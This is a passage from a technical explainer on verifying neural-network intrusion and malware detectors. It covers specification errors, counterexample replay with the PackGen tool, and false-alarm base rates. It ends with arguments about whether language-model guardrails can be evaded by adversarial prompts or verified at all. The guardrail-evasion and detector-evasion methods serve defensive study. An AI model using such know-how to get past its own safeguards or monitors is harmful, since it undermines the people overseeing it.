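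РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports Anthropic's caution that verified software can still have faults, since each guarantee covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The proofs apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs that have all their libraries built in and run in a model of Linux. Most security products run on other processors and use several threads, so a vendor couldn't simply reuse these proofs.

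A no-crash proof would still be valuable for a malware scanner, because an attacker can send it a malformed file in the hope that it crashes before reaching a verdict. But an extractor that stops counting imports after the first hundred doesn't crash either. The robustness proofs in earlier sections need properties about the numbers themselves, such as

- for every recorded connection, t = f + g;
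- for every program z and every string of bytes p, appending p to z leaves the import count unchanged.

The first would have exposed the extractor that counted packet headers. The second connects a real edit to its effect on the features, so a developer could know without relying on tests that appending bytes can't lower the count. It is probably harder to prove than the absence of crashes, because it compares two runs of the extractor.

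Writing such rules down may be useful even without a formal proof. Anthropic tested how well the model Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover 21 logic bugs, cases where software breaks an intended rule, in a database and several decoders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 8 by attempting informal correctness proofs from the source code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule each bug violated. Model-assisted fuzzing found none of the bugs without the rules and one with them. The supplied rules showed the model where to look, so a developer who writes rules without knowing of any bug should expect a smaller benefit.

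Verified code also runs on top of other software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is about a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. An entry with the same title on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results. Over 105 million test runs, there were no memory errors in the verified application code, but there were two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A verified extractor that used this runtime could have had the same flaw, so its developer would still need to fuzz the complete program.

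## How can a specification be tested and improved?

A proof can mislead if the specification is wrong, even when the verifier, the feature extractor and the deployed arithmetic are correct. The verifier can't detect such errors because it takes the specification as given. Developers can find many of them by testing the specification, often without running the network.

### Rules that are true for the wrong reason

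Cordeiro and colleagues write a specification as P(x) ⟹ Q(f(x)). If no input x meets condition P, every network satisfies the specification, so a verifier finds no counterexample. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) treats the lack of a counterexample as a sign that the network behaves as desired.

The traffic rules in Flood's thesis would have this fault if someone copied them literally. GoodHTTP, the rule for ordinary web visits, requires every feature to lie between 0 and 1 but also requires the first packet's size to equal 52. No vector meets both conditions, so any network would satisfy the rule. The researchers presumably scaled the sizes in their code. The proof took hours on the largest network, which suggests the verifier had inputs to check.

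A developer can check whether a rule has conditions that no input can meet by using the verifier to try to prove the same rule with the opposite label. If the verifier proves both the original rule and this version, no input meets the conditions, because a network can't give one input two labels.

This test misses conditions that some vectors meet but no real object does. Take the rule "if the client and the server each send at most 1 kilobyte and the total is at least 5 kilobytes, the flow is malicious". Unless the query also requires the total to equal the sum of the two amounts (t = f + g), many vectors meet the conditions, though no real flow can. A developer who counted the recorded flows that meet them would find none and would know to recheck the rule.

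A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. Flood found that rules a network satisfied at the first attempt often had trivial conditions. One way to detect such rules is to damage the network on purpose and check whether the proof fails. In the flow detector from earlier sections, raising the weight on total traffic from 1.5 to 15 lowers the score of the padded flow (3, 1, 4) from 0.75 to −12.75, so the padding proof should fail. If the proof still succeeds after every such change, the rule restricts the network very little.

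### Coverage and contradictions

Flood notes that researchers usually assume their specifications are correct. He and his colleagues instead tested theirs by counting how many recorded flows met their rules (see the section on traffic rules). This test is more informative when the recorded flows are varied. Flood found that 64% of the traffic classes in the CIC IDS 2018 dataset are profoundly repetitive. If 10,000 recorded flows come from one attack script with one setting, learning that all of them meet the rules is little more informative than learning that one does.

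In another experiment, Flood generated flooding attacks with 125 combinations of bandwidth and web page size and mixed them with traffic from an internet backbone. A simple detector that used packet sizes had an F1 score of 0.681 on this mixture, compared with 1.0 on a flooding attack from the 2017 dataset. A developer could report coverage by attack tool and setting as well as by flow, so that thousands of nearly identical flows don't hide a gap in coverage.

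Two rules contradict each other if some input meets the conditions of both but they require different labels. No network can satisfy both rules, however long it is trained. A constraint solver can check each pair of rules without the network, which takes 4,950 checks for 100 rules. Checking pairs is enough to find every contradiction when each rule requires a fixed label.

Checking rules in pairs can miss contradictions among rules about bounded features, which require the label to stay the same while a feature moves within an interval. Suppose one rule requires this for packet sizes from 100 to 200 bytes and another for sizes from 200 to 300. Together they require the same label from 100 to 300. If a third rule makes a flow benign at 120 bytes and a fourth makes the same flow malicious at 280, the four rules contradict each other although no two of them do. Flood kept the limits of his rules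 narrow partly because wider limits risk contradictions.

Consistent rules can still be wrong. The HulkAttacks rule, with its misprinted label "benign", doesn't overlap with any rule that requires "malicious", so a contradiction check would miss the error. Comparing the rule with labelled data would expose it, because recorded Hulk attacks that meet the rule's conditions are labelled "malicious".

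### Genuine and false counterexamples

When a verifier returns a counterexample, someone has to decide whether the network or the specification is at fault. Flood and colleagues made this decision by hand, dozens of times for some rules. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, but they studied only images, namely handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

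Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample false if an expert would accept the network's new label. For example, a verifier may alter a 0 until it also looks like a 6. The network then breaks the local robustness property by outputting "6", but that label is reasonable. In place of an expert, they used nine other digit classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For photographs, they used thirteen classifiers and required at least four to give the label.

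On one digit network, α,β-CROWN returned 695 counterexamples, and the vote marked 48 of them (6.9%) as false. The researchers then checked all 695 themselves. They agreed with 35 of those 48 and found another 44 false ones, for a total of 79 (11.4%). The vote therefore found fewer than half of the false counterexamples. The paper gives the false share as 12.86%, but its figure for the genuine share, 88.63%, implies 11.4%.

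Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification to allow any label the other classifiers had accepted for the original image. The share of false counterexamples fell to 3.2%, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307.

A false counterexample in this sense, such as the altered digit, is a possible input, whereas a spurious counterexample in security corresponds to no real object. Both kinds occur in security. If a verifier reduces a flood to three requests a minute, the resulting flow is realisable, but "benign" may now be the correct label.

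Letting detectors vote on labels would be risky for malware because they often learn from similar data, so one trick may fool several of them. The vote would then label a real evasion "benign", and a specification revised to match the vote would allow it.

### Replaying a counterexample as real traffic

A more reliable test is to turn the counterexample into real traffic, run the feature extractor on it again, and check whether the label is still wrong. Replaying the flow detector's spurious counterexample (1.6, 1.4, 3.4) would produce a flow with a total of 3 instead of 3.4. The detector would catch this flow, which scores 0.45, and the developer would learn that the specification lacks the constraint t = f + g.

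Flood and colleagues automated this in their 2025 paper on generating traffic from feature-level specifications. Their tool, PackGen, reads a recording of an attack's traffic and describes each packet by its direction, approximate size, approximate delay, protocol, TCP flags and a few other fields. It then builds a Markov chain, which records how often each kind of packet follows another. PackGen can generate new traffic by walking through the chain at random and writing a packet at each step.

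The full procedure has four stages:

1. The researchers write a rule in Vehicle for each recorded attack flow: if only certain features change, and only within certain limits, the label must stay "malicious".
2. The verifier Marabou searches for a counterexample.
3. Another program writes the counterexample's packet sizes and delays into the PackGen chain.
4. PackGen generates a traffic recording, which goes through the feature extractor and the detector like any other.

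To test PackGen by itself, they recorded about 4,000 flows of a denial-of-service attack on a web server and generated another 4,000. Attackers sent an average of 5.99 packets per flow in the recording and 6.01 in the generated traffic, and statistical tests found no significant difference in any of the eight size and count features. Such tests can't establish that two distributions are identical, although Flood calls one pair "certainly identical". Timing was harder to reproduce. The best of four methods still gave flow durations that differed by about 0.3 seconds, which could matter for an evasion that depends on small delays.

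They then attacked two small detectors, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The attacker could change the size of its own packets by about 20%, delay them by about a second, or do both. The table gives the share of flows for which each method found an evasion:

| Detector | Attacker can change | Gradient attack | Vehicle and Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | sizes, delays or both | 100% | 100% |
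| Adversarially trained | sizes | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| | delays | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| | both | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The numbers originally headed "Adv. Acc." must be the attack's success rates, not the detector's accuracy under attack (the Usual meaning), because the researchers report finding evasions for every network. Adversarial training therefore helped little against these realistic changes. According to the abstract, the method outperforms the gradient attack, but it did so in only one comparison, by 1.5 points. Its more important advantage is that Marabou is complete, so unlike a gradient attack, it can't miss a counterexample.

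PackGen produced evasive traffic for every combination of detector and attacker. Flood and colleagues report only a tick for each combination, so a reader can't tell what share of counterexamples yielded evasive traffic. They also don't report whether the modified traffic would still overload a server. PackGen generates both the attacker's packets and the server's replies, and a real server might respond differently to delayed or larger packets. A stronger test would send the attacker's packets to a live server, record its replies, and measure the damage to the server as well as the detector's label.

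Replay was also easy here because the detector reads individual packet sizes and delays, which PackGen can copy directly. The researchers leave more complex features to future work. As with the Android attacks, a failed replay may only mean that the tool is limited, so the developer should identify which constraint an input breaks before excluding it from the specification.

### Where specifications come from

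Rules written by experts can describe why an attack works. For example, a flooding attack has to make many requests, so a rule about the time between connections can apply to attack tools that nobody has recorded. But these rules also reflect the experts' assumptions, and Flood suggests extracting rules from training data to reduce this bias.

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) uses recorded observations to generate rules for networks outside security. Its tool, SpecTRA, generated 30 rules for networks that choose the quality of streamed video and one for networks that control how fast a computer sends data. The verifier α,β-CROWN had ten minutes to check each rule. It proved some, found counterexamples to others, and timed out on the rest. A counterexample may mean that the network is wrong or that the rule reflects a coincidence in the data.

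SpecTRA's rules cover only some of the inputs, and the researchers limited the others to the ranges they had observed. Those limits are reasonable for ordinary network conditions, but an attacker could deliberately go outside them.

Flood proposes deriving specifications automatically from the model instead. A certification method such as BARS would estimate the region where the label stays constant, and a verifier would shrink that region until it could prove that the label is constant throughout. He has not tested this. The resulting specification would describe what the model already does, including its mistakes. For example, the method might derive the rule that files full of video game strings are benign from the Cylance detector described in the first section, and then prove that the detector follows this rule.

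A second neural network can replace a condition that nobody knows how to write down. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a driving network that must slow down whenever another network, trained to recognise stop signs, detects one. For email, the second network might recognise requests for passwords. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data so that they don't share systematic errors. The proof still doesn't cover password requests that the second network fails to recognise.

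A cost model limits the attacker by money or effort rather than by distance. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, a specification can cover every change with

Σ cᵢ·|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ B,

where B is the attacker's budget. Verifiers that accept linear constraints can handle this. A developer might estimate the costs from market prices, as Chen and colleagues did for Twitter accounts. For a spammer who earns $500 per account, a specification could leave out the switch to a very short name, which adds about $1,300. The formula assumes that costs add up, but a spammer may buy one old account that has a short name and many followers.

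Language models can also draft specifications. In the Anthropic project described in the previous section, Claude turned fuzz tests into formal specifications for ordinary software. Those tests already defined what the software must not do, such as crash. There is no equally clear standard for malicious traffic, so a developer would still need to check a draft rule for impossible conditions, contradictions and gaps in coverage.

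### Rules that become wrong

A rule that a fixed network has been proven to follow can become wrong when traffic changes, even though the proof stays valid. Suppose a rule classifies web connections from one address in quick succession as malicious, and a customer then moves its 500 employees behind one shared internet address. Their normal visits now arrive moments apart, so the detector is guaranteed to flag them. Retraining on the new traffic doesn't help if the developer keeps enforcing the rule, because the training will push the network back towards the old behaviour.

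Attackers also change their methods, for example by spreading a flood over more machines. Fewer attacks then meet the rule's conditions, although the proof still holds and the rule may still be correct for the attacks it covers.

An operator can detect either change by counting each week how many flows meet each rule and comparing the labels the rules require with analysts' findings. A fall in the share of confirmed attacks that meet a rule suggests that attackers have changed their behavior. If more harmless flows meet a rule that requires a malicious label, that suggests a change in normal traffic.

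Flood and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar datasets are only weak evidence about such changes, because the attacks varied but all the benign traffic came from similar simulations.

### Why rules about benign traffic matter

Most research datasets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real network traffic does. Flood acknowledges that his experiments, which use evenly split data, don't address what the right ratio of attacks to benign traffic is.

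Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign flows. The detector produces 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is correct. At one minute per alarm, the company would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days. Catching every attack would add one correct alarm a day, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 99,000 false ones.

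A proof can make this problem worse. If 0.1% of benign flows meet the conditions of a proved malicious rule, the detector is certain to raise 10,000 false alarms a day. The rule's false alarms will outnumber attacks if more than one benign flow in 100,000 meets it. The denial-of-service detector's test data had 211,174 benign flows. Even if none of them met the rule, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.4 in 100,000, or about 140 false alarms a day. Testing a malicious rule properly therefore takes a lot of benign traffic.

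Proved benign rules prevent false alarms on the flows they cover. To guarantee at most 1,000 false alarms a day through proofs alone, the rules would have to cover 99.99% of benign flows, and the rules of Flood and colleagues covered far fewer. A narrow rule can still be useful if it targets a frequent source of alarms. If software updates cause 40,000 of the 100,000 false alarms, a proved rule for updates removes all 40,000. The rule's conditions should include something that an attacker can't easily imitate, since the detector must also accept any attack that meets them.

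### Can a specification of malice be complete?

Flood argues that no specification of malicious traffic can be complete. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) presents a proof of a similar claim about language models. According to NIST, where Vassilev works, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters that block forbidden requests) is robust against every adversarial prompt.

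The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one gives a longer one.
2. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then try all prompts and proofs in turn, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
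4. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n. If the rest of it takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, its length is about 10,020 bits. It outputs x, although supposedly only programs longer than a million bits can do so. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any x.

This rules out a checker that can verify every true statement about the length of programs that output forbidden prompts. It doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy, because a filter can block a prompt without using any information about the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is finite and, though useless, impossible to evade. The paper also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the prompts in the proof aren't evasions. Practical guardrails may well always have gaps,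 because people can phrase a request in so many ways, but the evidence for that comes from successful attacks rather than from this theorem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a stronger argument, which is closer to malware detection because it concerns programs. Suppose a program tries to solve a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If every safe program had finite evidence of its safety that a machine could check, a computer could decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. So no checkable rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. Anyone can still confirm a violation by running the program until it happens.

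*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a related result: no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and no others when danger depends on what a program computes. It also shows that a finite blacklist of individual programs always misses some dangerous ones. A rule such as "at least 32 opened files" avoids this second limit because it covers infinitely many programs.

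These two results rule out a perfect automatic test for malice, but they don't rule out verification, which checks whether a particular network gives the required label to every input in a stated set. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always stops, and a complete verifier can always determine whether the labels are correct given enough time. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes still guarantee a list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, if it may decide the remaining cases either way. The difficult cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but an attacker can write them on purpose.

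The reply supports the validity of the proof, but it doesn't show that the product is secure, because attackers can look for inputs outside the stated set. Vassilev's theorem doesn't support the broader claim, but his practical advice is still useful. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The developer of a verified classifier can also check the input from each successful attack against the specification. If the input lies outside the stated set, the developer can find the condition that excluded it, widen that condition, retrain the network, and verify it again.
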